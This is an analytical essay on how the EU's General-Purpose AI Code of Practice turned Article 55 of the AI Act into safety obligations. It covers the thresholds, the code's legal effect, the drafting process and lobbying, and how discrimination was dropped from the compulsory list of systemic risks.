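# Turning mass stakeholder consultation into precise AI safety obligations

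## What must be decided before a legal duty becomes a technical AI safety rule?

European Union legislators adopted the AI Act, the bloc's general law on artificial intelligence, in 2024. Most of its rules concern AI systems with a particular use, such as deciding who gets a place in education. Late in the negotiations, legislators added separate rules for general-purpose AI models (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). These models can perform a wide range of tasks and include the models behind chatbots. A company that develops such a model and places it on the European market is its "provider". Providers of the most advanced models have the heaviest duties because those models may carry "systemic risk", which is roughly a danger that is specific to the most capable models and can spread at scale.

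Those duties appear in one short article, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page. The provider must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and mitigate possible systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack. Article 55 does not specify which tests to run, what result counts as a pass, or when a provider must hold a model back.

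Most of that detail went into a second document, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the code"), which the European Commission, the EU's executive, published on 10 July 2025. According to the Commission, thirteen independent experts led the drafting, with more than 1,400 participants. Nine of the thirteen (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) wrote the safety and security chapter, which deals with Article 55.

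### The decisions inside the duty

Before a provider can know whether it may release a newly trained model, somebody has to answer seven questions of more than one kind.

| Decision | What the Act supplies | Fact or value? |
|---|---|---|
| Which harms count? | A general definition of systemic risk | Mainly value. Evidence can show that a model could cause a harm, but not that the harm is grave enough to regulate. |
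| Which models fall under the duty? | A presumption based on training computation, and a power for the Commission to designate models | Mixed. Capability is a fact; how many harmless models to burden in order to catch a dangerous one is not. |
| What does the provider measure? | "Model evaluation", including adversarial testing | Mainly fact: which tests predict harm. |
| How well must it run the test? | Protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art" | Mixed |
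| What result is too dangerous? | Nothing | Mainly value |
| Who checks? | The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises providers | Mixed. Competence is a fact; whom to trust is a judgement. |
| What follows from a bad result? | A duty to mitigate; Commission powers to request measures, including a recall, and to fine | Mainly value, given the facts about which safeguards work. |

How good a test must be is only partly a technical question. If testers give a model little time, poor tools or clumsy instructions, its score will understate what it can do. Researchers call the work of drawing out a model's full ability "elicitation". Anyone with access can check how much the score rises with extra effort, but deciding when to stop involves a trade-off. An extra month of testing costs the provider money and delays a product that people may want, while stopping early exposes the public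 to the risk of a missed danger.

Deciding what result is too dangerous depends even more on a value judgment. Suppose that, in a trial, people without laboratory training complete 20% of the steps of a hazardous procedure on their own and 30% with a model's help. Experts can argue about the sample size or whether the steps resemble the real procedure, but no further experiment will show whether the public ought to accept the ten-point difference. Participants in a consultation can easily mix these two arguments, because those who find the risk tolerable have a good reason to attack the test and those who find it intolerable have a good reason to defend it.

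### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Most attempts to make such a decision precise produce a threshold, which triggers a consequence when a model crosses it. Rule-writers use three types, which differ in what they measure.

A compute threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for providers, a model normally qualifies as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Act sets a higher threshold, 10^25 FLOP, for presuming systemic risk. The main attraction of a compute threshold is that a provider can estimate the number before training ends, but someone still has to decide which computation to count. Under the guidelines themselves (European Commission, 2025),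 a provider that generates 100 synthetic training samples and keeps the best ten counts the computation for all 100, unless the synthetic data are publicly accessible.

A capability threshold depends on what the model can do in a test. Such a rule might forbid the release of any model that can break into a typical company network without human help. This measures danger much more directly than a count of operations does, but any weakness in the test is also a weakness in the rule. The code's "systemic risk tiers", which each signatory defines for itself, are based mainly on capabilities.

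A risk threshold sets a limit on the probability and severity of harm. For example, it might require that the yearly chance of a model contributing to an attack causing a billion euros of damage stay below one in 10,000. Risk is the quantity people care about, and also the hardest to estimate. Under the code, providers must estimate probability and severity, but Samwald and colleagues accept a label such as "moderate" or "critical" as well as a range of percentages and euros. Even with an estimate, someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

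These types of threshold can be combined. A compute threshold can determine who has to test, and a capability threshold can determine which test results require safeguards. A risk estimate can then justify where the capability threshold is set. Compute is the easiest of the three to verify, but it is also the least directly related to harm.

### The legal instruments and their effect

It matters whether such a line appears in a statute or in the code. A statute such as the AI Act binds every provider within its scope, whether or not the provider agrees. Normally only the legislature can change it, but the Act leaves one such line to the regulator: the European Commission must adjust the 10^25 FLOP threshold when technological developments make that necessary. The code has a weaker legal basis. Under *Article 56* of the Act, the AI Office encourages and facilitates the drafting of codes. The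 Commission assesses whether a code covers the statutory obligations, taking the opinion of the AI Board, on which each member state has a seat. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* records that the Commission and the Board have confirmed that this code is adequate. A provider that signs it, a "signatory", may then rely on it to show compliance with the Act.

A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that a standards organisation writes at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities treat it as compliant with the requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise.

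Article 55(2) lets providers "rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard appears, but its next sentence grants a presumption of conformity only for harmonised standards. Article 56 contains no presumption for codes either. Commentators often wrongly credit the code with this presumption. For example, a law firm's note on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, promises "a presumption of compliance" to companies that sign.

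The code's opening pages weakly support the same conclusion. Samwald and colleagues state there that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", but many legal presumptions are rebuttable, so evidence can fall short of conclusive and still carry a presumption. Recital 41 of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a July 2026 package of amendments to the Act (available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database), is much clearer: codes "have limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Recitals explain a law and do not bind on their own, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* notes, but courts read the articles in light of them, and here the recital and the article agree.

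The same package removed the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act, a binding decision that would have given the code general validity across the EU. Under the new Article 56(6), in the text from the Council of the EU (2026), the Commission can only assess whether a code is adequate, and it must publish that assessment.

Signing the code still has advantages. The European Commission has committed to focusing its enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the code, and it may treat their adherence as a mitigating factor when it sets a fine. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission has had the power to impose them since 2 August 2026. A provider that does not sign must show compliance by other means. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on signing the code suggests a "gap analysis", in which the company compares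 its own measures with those in the code, and warns that non-signatories may face more requests for information and for access to their models. Signatories can withdraw at any time.

The Commission says the code "does not impose obligations", which is legally correct because the obligations come from Article 55. In practice, though, a company that has to explain where it departs from the code is already measuring itself against the code, whether or not it has signed.

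Guidelines are formally the weakest instrument. The European Commission writes them itself, they bind nobody, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Signatories to the code also agree to read its safety chapter "in accordance with any AI Office guidance" on the Act. The regulator can therefore change what a phrase in the code means in practice without redrafting it or asking anyone to sign again.

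### Why legislators hand over the details

Legislators could have written tests and limits into Article 55. One reason to leave them to the code is that testing methods change quickly and a code can be updated faster than a statute. The AI Office intends to review the code at least every two years, but this advantage is limited, since legislators amended the AI Act itself about two years after adopting it. The code has a clearer advantage in speed over formal standards. It came out about ten weeks after its deadline of 2 May 2025. For high-risk AI systems, which a separate part of the Act covers, the EU postponed the main obligations to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Recital 40 of the amending law on EUR-Lex gives the late arrival of standards as one reason for the postponement and late national authorities as another.

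Expertise is the second reason. Members of a parliament do not know how to test whether a model can help someone make a weapon, and even specialists are still working it out. Samwald and colleagues describe the search for effective methods as "an evolving challenge". Much of the relevant knowledge is held by the companies that build the models, so they are hard to exclude from the discussion even though they have a stake in the outcome.

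Expertise does not entitle anyone to settle the value judgements, however. Wide consultation is supposed to give those judgements legitimacy. Under *Article 56*, codes should take "due account of the needs and interests of all interested parties", including affected people, but the parties have unequal roles. The AI Office may invite providers and national authorities "to participate in the drawing-up" of a code, whereas civil society, academia and the rest of industry "may support the process".

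A voluntary code also depends on the companies it regulates agreeing to sign it. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing for the European Parliament, calls the signatures of all major providers an important step in implementing the Act. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Companies have leverage during the drafting of a voluntary code because a strict text that nobody signs would achieve little. The Commission also had leverage, because it could impose common rules for all providers under Article 56(9) if no adequate code emerged. Refusing to sign does not release a company from Article 55.

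### Capture, dilution and discretion

Critics of such processes raise three concerns, each of which needs different evidence: that companies will bend the rules, that compromise will weaken them, and that someone outside the consultation will make the real decisions.

Capture means that the regulated industry deliberately turns a rule away from the public interest and towards its own. Showing it requires a provision (or a gap) that leaves the public worse off, evidence that companies sought it, and grounds for thinking that their pressure produced it. Only the first can be found in the text of the rule. Lobbying is not capture if the drafters refused what a company asked for, or accepted it because it made the rule better.

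Dilution is the weakening of an obligation between drafts, whoever caused it and for whatever reason, so comparing two versions of the text is enough to identify it. For example, "will" becomes "may", a number becomes "adequate", or a duty moves from the binding measures to a list of examples. Vaguer wording is not always weaker, though, because a duty to run whatever tests are needed to rule out a harm may demand more than a duty to run three named tests.

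Discretion is the power to decide what the text leaves open. It is present if two honest readers with the same facts could disagree about whether a company has complied, and the wording supports both. It belongs to whoever's reading prevails, which means the drafters while they write, the company when it designs its tests, and the regulator when it reviews them. "State of the art" in Article 55 clearly leaves discretion. That is not obviously bad, since it lets the AI Office expect more of a provider in 2027 than anyone could have specified in 2025. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that extensive provider discretion and industry involvement in standard-setting could dilute the constraints on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. That may well happen, but discretion in a final text shows dilution only if an earlier draft allowed less discretion.

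A rule can also weaken without regulatory capture. For example, a draft might require every provider to hire outside evaluators before each release. University researchers might object that too few qualified evaluators exist and that their methods conflict. This concern is realistic, since the European Commission acknowledged in 2025 that the field of external evaluators was "still developing" and that its methods might at first be inconsistent. If the drafters then limit the duty to cases where suitable evaluators are available, they weaken it, because providers are exempt when none are available and someone has discretion to judge who is suitable. But no company asked for the change, and the drafters had a reason they could defend in public. Even if companies welcome the change, that doesn't prove they brought it about.

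Large providers might also press for an expensive testing procedure that adds little safety, knowing that smaller rivals cannot afford it. Each draft would then look stricter than the one before, even though large providers had captured the rule.

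## How did about a thousand participants produce the EU code for general-purpose AI?

The AI Office opened the process on 30 July 2024, two days before the AI Act entered into force, and had nine months to meet the deadline of 2 May 2025. According to *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the Office first leaned towards drafting the code in private but changed course after public and political pressure.

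A written consultation on what the code should contain opened that day and drew almost 430 submissions. The same day, the European AI Office invited applications to take part in the drafting rounds through its *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024). The Office addressed the call to model providers, "downstream" companies that build those models into their own products, other industry groups, civil society, academics and independent experts. It also invited organisations of rightsholders, such as authors and publishers whose work may end up in training data. Applicants had until 25 August.

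Nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening session on 30 September, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). The AI Office divided the work among four groups and appointed thirteen experts as chairs and vice-chairs ("the chairs") to lead them. The first group dealt with transparency and copyright, the second with identifying and assessing systemic risk, the third with technical safeguards, and the fourth with risk governance inside companies. The last three groups produced a single chapter, Safety and Security.

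### How many people took part, and who they were

Sources give different figures for the number of participants. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page, about 1,000 people answered the call and met its conditions. *Coded for Privileged Access* gives a figure of nearly 400, but this counts organisations, some of which sent several people. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, carried out that investigation with the German group LobbyControl.

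The third figure, "over 1,400", is the European Commission's total from July 2025. It includes the member states' representatives on the AI Board, but they don't explain the increase, because the Commission had already included them in its earlier figure of about 1,000. The later total probably covers everyone who took part at any stage. Adding the 430 consultation responses to the original 1,000 would also give a little over 1,400, but it would double-count anyone in both groups. "About a thousand" is the better figure for how many people could comment on a given draft.

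Model providers made up only about 4% of the participants, and Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that fifteen US companies were nearly half of those on the list for the provider workshops, which implies a little over thirty companies, or about 8% of the participating organisations. But the process had no votes, so headcount mattered less than time to read the drafts and access to the people writing them, and providers had more of both. One person at a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that the large technology firms' policy teams outnumber those of all the civil society organisations combined.

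### Three drafts in four months

In each round, the chairs published a draft, participants discussed it in online meetings and commented in writing, and the chairs wrote the next version.

| Text | Published | Written comments due | Days to comment | Days from deadline to next text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | 14 | 21 |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 27 | 55 |
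| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | 19 | 102 |
| Final code | 10 July 2025 | None | – | – |

The chairs warned in the first draft's opening statement that they might add, remove or change measures. Participants sent 354 written submissions in reply, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The chairs had three weeks to consider these and produce a new text, while also presenting their work to the AI Board, its steering group on general-purpose AI and a working group of the European Parliament. Outside consultants helped, and Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said that they reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters, so the chairs may have read some arguments only in summary.

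The haste affected the text. In *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2025) wrote that they had spent most of their time refining individual commitments and measures, and less on making the parts fit together or easy to understand.

Participants were short of time too. Their longest comment period, for the second draft, ran over Christmas and New Year. Written comments were due on 15 January, but the governance group met on 16 January and the copyright discussion was on the 17th, so participants had to comment on those parts before they could hear the chairs explain them. Civil society groups often had only one or two people following the whole process, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, and some deadlines to request a speaking slot passed before participants had seen the document under discussion.

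The Commission had announced the third draft for the week of 17 February, but it came out on 11 March. *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, a legal analysis from that period, reports that the chairs wanted more time to reflect the feedback and make the text legally robust. Those are good reasons for a delay, but participants told the campaigners that the AI Office did not explain it and then released the draft without notice. The European Writers' Council complained to Henna Virkkunen, the responsible EU commissioner, about a "rushed procedure".

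No further public draft appeared after 30 March. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) had promised the final code for May, but it took until July. The clearest explanation comes from Alexander Peukert, a law professor who co-chaired the copyright work. In *AI Regulation Made in Frankfurt*, a Goethe University Frankfurt article on his role, he attributes the delay mainly to coordination between the code's authors and the Commission's departments. Outsiders were still unsure of the date on 8 July, two days before publication, when slides by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) listed the code as due "in the coming days?".

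### What a participant could do in a meeting

Each of the four working groups had about 300 members, according to MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*, a critical commentary on a law blog. The groups' combined membership exceeds 1,000 because people could join more than one. Discussions that large need strict rules, which the AI Office set.

MediaLaws lists four ways to contribute: answering polls during the meeting, applying in advance for one of ten speaking slots, submitting a question through an online form, and filling in a questionnaire on the draft. With 300 members, about one in thirty could speak. The others submitted questions beforehand through Slido, an online polling tool, and voted for the ones they most wanted answered. The AI Office normally took the top ten, though Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said it sometimes avoided controversial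 ones. Participants could not unmute themselves, and there was no open chat. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a freedom-of-expression organisation, said people could react to a speaker only with emojis.

The Commission describes the same meetings more favourably, as a chance for participants to give spoken feedback and question the chairs. The two descriptions are compatible, because some people spoke and asked questions while nearly everyone else watched.

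Voting on questions can show what worries a large group, but it is a poor way to settle technical points. Suppose a specialist raises a question about a proposed test that would miss a dangerous ability unless testers had several weeks with the model. If few others in the meeting understand the problem, the question may get too few votes to be answered. Voting also favours groups that can organise support, and some participants didn't know who their allies were. Nicole Pfister Fetz, secretary general of the European Writers' Council, asked for a full list of individual participants but did not get one. She wrote down the names she saw on the screen and looked people up afterwards.

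Written comments suited detailed arguments much better, and the Commission counted more than 1,600 submissions over the whole process. But commenters can't correct a misunderstanding or reply to a rival's objection, and the drafters can't ask what a vague sentence meant without arranging another conversation.

### Workshops, minutes and private meetings

Besides attending the ordinary meetings, providers regularly met the chairs in separate workshops. The first took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft, and by late March 2025 the Commission's timetable had reached the "fourth provider workshops". The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) justified the arrangement by pointing out that providers are the code's main addressees.

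That is a fair reason, since providers would have to carry out the measures, knew best what was technically possible, and have a larger role than other groups under Article 56 itself. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain suggested seeing the process as a compromise, in which the AI Office gave providers direct access and included civil society, which the Act did not require. But claims made in a closed workshop go unchallenged. If a company tells the chairs that a test would take six months, an independent evaluator who has run it in three weeks can't respond without knowing about the claim.

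Minutes could have dealt with much of this problem. In December 2024 the Commission stated that minutes of the provider workshops "will be shared with all plenary participants". On 30 April 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory reported that, according to its sources, participants had not received them. The AI Office could still have sent them after that, but the last round of written comments had closed a month earlier, so they would have been of little use to anyone who wanted to reply.

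Civil society groups had long asked for a workshop of their own. In March 2025 the Commission announced that the chairs planned to invite them, along with downstream companies, to additional sessions. Van der Geest describes a single workshop near the end of the process, at which organisers told the groups that only minor changes were still possible. MediaLaws appears to be wrong in claiming that civil society never got one.

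Providers and other stakeholders also asked the chairs for private one-to-one meetings, which the AI Office encouraged. Peukert thought these meetings produced useful clarifications but saw a risk of undue influence, so he kept a public diary of them. Goethe University Frankfurt's *List of meetings held by Professor Peukert* shows that he discussed the second draft with OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, Getty Images, the German press agency and the Open Future Foundation, a non-profit. After the open rounds had ended, he spoke with OpenAI on 15 April, the press agency on 17 April and an association of scientific publishers on 21 May. In late June he discussed the "final version" with the German, Italian and Finnish governments, two weeks before the public could read it.

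The diary is good evidence that private access extended beyond technology companies, at least for copyright. It doesn't cover the Safety and Security chapter, where the organised opposition to providers was different. People who might be harmed by a cyberattack on a hospital have no equivalent of the trade associations that represent rightsholders' financial interests. Near the end of the process, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) accused the Commission of giving privileged access to a few leading US companies. Such access would not by itself show that those companies changed the text.

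### Who held the pen

The participants commented and the chairs wrote. No participant had a vote, and the chairs did not need a consensus.

The Commission gave the job of drafting the AI code to outside experts, which was new. The EU had used voluntary codes for technology companies before, most prominently the 2018 Code of Practice on Disinformation, in which online platforms promised to act against false and misleading content. Critics objected that it had no means of enforcement, and a strengthened version followed in 2022. The AI code follows the same outline, with voluntary commitments, EU supervision and revision based on experience. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* identifies a closer precedent in the codes of conduct under the EU's data protection law, because companies can use those codes to demonstrate legal compliance. In both earlier cases, the companies concerned or their associations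 prepared the commitments.

The chairs' independence had limits. According to Goethe University Frankfurt's article, the chairs published no draft without first coordinating with the Commission's hierarchy, which sometimes gave detailed feedback, and the Commission's influence on the code "can hardly be overstated". Because the code needed a positive adequacy assessment, the Commission could block a provision it disliked, even though the chairs' names were on the cover.

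Within those limits, the chairs chose which objections to accept, how to word compromises, and what to do when two groups of participants wanted opposite things. They had the most freedom after 30 March, when nobody outside could see the text changing. The third draft contained eighteen commitments, sixteen of them on safety and security, while the final code has twelve in all. The code may not have become weaker, since drafters can merge two commitments without removing any duty, but the participants as a body never had an open round in which to check.

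Much could depend on the chairs' judgement about how many companies the safety duties would cover. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces a statement in which the chairs responsible for that chapter say they wrote it for only about 5 to 15 providers, because the duties were meant only for the most advanced models. Yet they cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass the Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold within a few years. Testing that the richest AI companies can afford may be too expensive for companies that pass the threshold later. The chairs asked the Commission to raise the threshold, make it easier for providers to contest the presumption it creates, or find another solution. To their credit, they had repeatedly and publicly told the AI Office about their assumption, but whether the code is proportionate now depends on decisions they could not make themselves.

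### The case for and against the chairs' discretion

The chairs explained their decisions mostly in general terms. With the second draft, they promised to communicate their reasoning through the text. In the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they wrote that they were trying to make the process as transparent and accessible as possible, and asked for more time to consult and deliberate. When the final code was published, the safety chairs called their chapter the best framework of its kind in the world. They acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" but did not list the trade-offs. A participant whose proposal had been dropped could not tell from the statement whether the chairs had found it technically wrong, legally impossible or unacceptable to the companies whose signatures the code needed.

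There is still a good case for having a small group write the code. A thousand people cannot write a coherent technical document in nine months. Had the AI Office required consensus, any determined minority, including the providers, could have blocked a strict rule or insisted on wording vague enough for everyone to accept. Independent authors could keep a provision that most companies disliked and reject a popular proposal that made no technical sense. They could also be chosen for their expertise. An opinion article in Euronews (2024), published before the appointments, urged the AI Office to include internationally renowned experts from outside Europe, where many leading AI safety researchers worked. The author expected this to make the code better and more legitimate. Most of the thirteen chairs eventually came from institutions outside the EU.

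Critics saw the same appointments as a weakness. MediaLaws questions whether people without a clear tie to an EU institution should shape how companies comply with EU law. In Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025), the legal scholar Martin Ebers objects that many of the academics leading the work had no legal training or experience of technical standardisation. He argues that the process had no structured rules and that the chairs used their freedom to add duties the Act does not contain, such as outside evaluation before release.

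Some of Ebers's criticisms go too far. He claims that the drafting took place without input from the European Parliament or oversight from member states, but the chairs had met representatives of both by mid-December 2024. He also makes the common mistake of saying that the code creates a presumption of conformity. His point about the rules for drafting is much stronger. An EU regulation governs how standards bodies write harmonised standards, whereas Article 56 specifies only who may take part in drawing up a code and what the code should cover. It sets no minimum time for comments and does not require the drafters to answer them, so the AI Office could set the procedure and change it as the work went on.

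The chairs needed some discretion, given the deadline and the number of participants. The secrecy was easier to avoid, because publishing a short explanation of each major change would not have limited that discretion. Participants may wait a long time to learn why their arguments failed. All thirteen chairs signed a confidentiality declaration, and until July 2030 they need the AI Office's written approval to disclose details of the drafting.

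## How did the drafters settle which risks count as systemic?

The AI Act defines systemic risk in one sentence, Article 3(65). The chairs had to turn that sentence into a list of harms that every signatory would assess before releasing a model. They published four versions of the list in eight months. Most entries stayed with new wording, but large-scale illegal discrimination was compulsory in the first two versions and not in the third. The dispute over that change is mainly about the word "specific" in the definition.

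### The definition, phrase by phrase

The definition, which Samwald and colleagues reprint in an appendix to the code, sets several conditions. The first is that a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" models, so the benchmark moves whenever somebody releases a better model. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, call this a "moving target problem". A model can fall outside the definition because a competitor has overtaken it, even though people use it the same way and it is no less dangerous.

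The same three academics set out three ways to read "specific". Suppose a new model makes it much easier for an amateur to attack a power grid, while older models helped only a little. If "specific" refers to the category of risk, cyberattacks don't qualify, because older models already help with them. If it refers to the level of risk (probability combined with severity), they qualify, because the new model raises that level significantly. On the broadest reading, a risk qualifies if it comes from a capability the most advanced models have, even if weaker models have it too. Ordinary text generation would then count as such a capability, and almost any serious harm could qualify.

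Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open definition but conclude that the law refers to the level of risk. Recital 110 of the Act describes systemic risks as increasing with a model's capabilities, and the Commission's guidelines assume that only the most advanced models have high-impact capabilities. Their conclusion is convincing because reading the word as a category could remove even biological weapons from the list, and the broadest reading would make the word redundant. But measuring by level has the uncomfortable result that a grave risk doesn't count if older models pose it to the same degree. For example, image models well behind the frontier can already produce fake nude pictures of real people.

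The risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market". This could be a purely economic condition, since the Act's legal basis is the EU's power to harmonise its internal market. Hacker and colleagues prefer a wider reading, in which fundamental rights are part of the legal order that makes up the market, though they admit the wording is inconclusive. The choice may make little practical difference. Biased hiring software, for example, has a market effect even on the economic reading, because it keeps people out of jobs that suit them.

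That impact must come either from the models' reach or from actual or "reasonably foreseeable" harm to fundamental rights, public health, safety, public security or society more broadly. Few serious harms fall outside this list. "Reasonably foreseeable" suggests an objective standard, based on what a careful company would foresee, but the definition doesn't specify how hard the company must look.

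Lastly, the risk must be one that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", which here means the companies that build products on a model. A bias in one widely used model could easily meet this condition by spreading into recruitment, lending and insurance software. So whether most of the disputed harms count as systemic depends on whether they are specific to frontier capabilities.

### Four versions of the list

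The chairs listed systemic risks before they had settled the criteria for including them. In *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2024) named six systemic risks and, just below the list, asked participants what should make a risk systemic and which others to add.

| Risk | First draft (Nov 2024) | Second draft (Dec 2024) | Third draft (March 2025) | Final code (July 2025) |
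|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Loss of control | Compulsory | Compulsory, as "loss of human oversight" | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Automated AI research | Compulsory | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
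| Manipulation | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Compulsory | Compulsory | Conditional | Example |
| Privacy | Optional | To consider | Conditional | Example |
| Child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | Open question | To consider | Conditional | Example |
| Environmental harm | Optional | To consider | Conditional | Example |
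| Concentration of power | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Example |

"Compulsory" means that every signatory must treat the risk as systemic. In the first draft, signatories "may" identify the optional risks. In the second, they "commit to considering" the additional ones. The third draft requires a signatory to assess a "conditional" risk only if the risk is specific to its model's high-impact capabilities and the signatory can reasonably foresee that the model will pose it as a systemic risk. In the final code, signatories "will draw upon" the examples when compiling their own list of possible systemic risks.

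The compulsory list first shrank from six risks to five when the chairs merged automated AI research into loss of human oversight. Discrimination is the only entry they later removed. The first draft already separated compulsory risks from a lower tier, although Corporate Europe Observatory dates that split to the second draft. The second draft strengthened the lower tier by turning an option to identify further risks into a commitment to consider them.

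The compulsory entries changed as well. Cyber offence originally covered offensive abilities such as finding software vulnerabilities, but from the second draft onwards covered only those that could enable large-scale, sophisticated attacks. In the third draft, the chairs widened the entry on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to cover accidents as well as attacks. The manipulation entry became narrower. The first draft included misinformation, loss of trust in the media and even the oversimplification of knowledge, whereas the final text requires a "strategic distortion" of behaviour or beliefs, which would probably exclude a model that misleads millions of people by mistake.

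In the second draft, Oliver and colleagues explained how they had chosen the risks. Some of their considerations came from the legal definition. Others concerned the nature of the harm, such as whether it would spread quickly, set off further harms or be impossible to reverse. The rest were practical, namely whether major international reports recognised the risk, whether model providers could assess it, and whether anyone had already shown how. The draft did not show how the drafters had applied these considerations to each risk, so participants could not check why discrimination was on the list and privacy was not. In the third draft, the chairs dropped the practical considerations because these might change over time and differ between companies.

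In a box in the second draft, the AI Office pointed out that systemic risk must mean the same for all providers, including those that do not sign the code. It suggested that the list of risks "might ultimately be better placed" in the Office's own guidelines. The list stayed in the code. Moving it would have been legally tidier, but would have shifted the choice of risks from the independent chairs to the regulator.

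### How discrimination left the compulsory list

The second draft's entry on discrimination was fairly narrow, covering large-scale illegal discrimination that arises from a model's own tendencies and excluding deliberate misuse. Its examples included the widespread use of models in high-stakes automated decisions about people, and a model that passes on discriminatory patterns to the many products built on it.

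In the third draft, published by the European Commission, the chairs moved "risk to non-discrimination" to a list of other risks "for potential consideration". They said they had sharpened the compulsory list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They called some of the risks they had left out serious, but said other laws dealt with them better, including the AI Act's rules for particular AI systems, the EU's data protection law and its laws on digital services and digital markets. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that Google and Microsoft had asked, in identical wording, for the discrimination risk to become optional, but the request alone doesn't establish why the chairs made the change.

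The move meant that a company that chose to assess discrimination would not have had to decide in advance how much of it was unacceptable. For compulsory risks, signatories had to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one they considered unacceptable. The third draft made tiers optional for all other risks, which the chairs attributed to feedback that tiers might not suit every risk.

### What the final text restored

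The final code strengthened the duty to look for discrimination risks but did not put discrimination back on the compulsory list. In the third draft, a signatory had to act on a further risk only where "it can be reasonably foreseen" that the model "will pose" it, so a company that foresaw no further risks could stop after the four compulsory ones.

Measure 2.1 of the final code, by Samwald and colleagues, has no such condition. Every signatory must carry out a search with three steps:

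1. It lists the possible systemic risks of its model, working from the five types of harm in the legal definition, such as harm to public health or fundamental rights.
2. It analyses the nature and sources of each risk on that list.
3. It decides which of them are systemic.

Under the second draft, a company whose model employers use to rank job applicants would have had to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination. Under the third, it could have skipped this if it saw no reason to expect a systemic problem. The final code requires it to at least consider risks to fundamental rights, with non-discrimination given as one example. It then examines possible sources of the risk, including "discriminatory bias" and the number of businesses using the model. If it decides that the new model poses no greater risk of discrimination than older ones, it can conclude that the risk is not specific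 to high-impact capabilities and stop there.

The chairs made two other changes that help the critics. They added "capabilities that could cause the persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" to the possible sources of systemic risk. They also required signatories to consider relevant information from the AI Office and the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. If the Office published evidence that a certain kind of model discriminates at scale, a signatory would have to consider it when compiling its list.

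The final text therefore restored a duty to search, but not the duty to assess discrimination in every case. Even the search leaves companies some discretion. Read strictly, "will draw upon" could mean that every example has to appear on a company's initial list, but the examples could also reasonably be read as prompts from which the company picks the relevant ones. Discrimination ended up with roughly the status privacy had in the second draft, though with a clearer procedure.

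### Frontier risks and fundamental rights

Defenders of the shorter list can point to the definition, which includes damage to fundamental rights among the effects a systemic risk may have but still requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. Employers could discriminate with simple scoring software long before chatbots existed, and a model's developer often can't see which applicants an employer rejects. Laws that bind the employer or the seller of the recruitment tool apply to parties much closer to the harm. The chairs responsible for the safety chapter still held this view after finishing it. In their closing statement, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, they asked the Commission to make clear that the duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities".

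Whether discrimination meets that condition depends partly on evidence, and the research that Hacker and colleagues review is mixed. Training with human or AI feedback can reduce some explicit biases in larger models. But implicit bias, which shows in a model's associations more than in its open statements, appears to increase with size in Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT models. The studies predate the leading models of 2026, which may behave differently.

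Hacker and colleagues conclude that large-scale discrimination counts as systemic, partly because people use advanced models more widely and trust them more. Wide use alone is a weak argument, since the definition treats reach separately from specificity. A better argument is that employers hand over decisions only to models that seem capable of making them. Greater capability could then increase the total harm even if it reduced the error rate. For example, a model that wrongly rejects 1% of ten million applicants harms 100,000 people, while a cruder one that wrongly rejects 3% of 100,000 harms 3,000.

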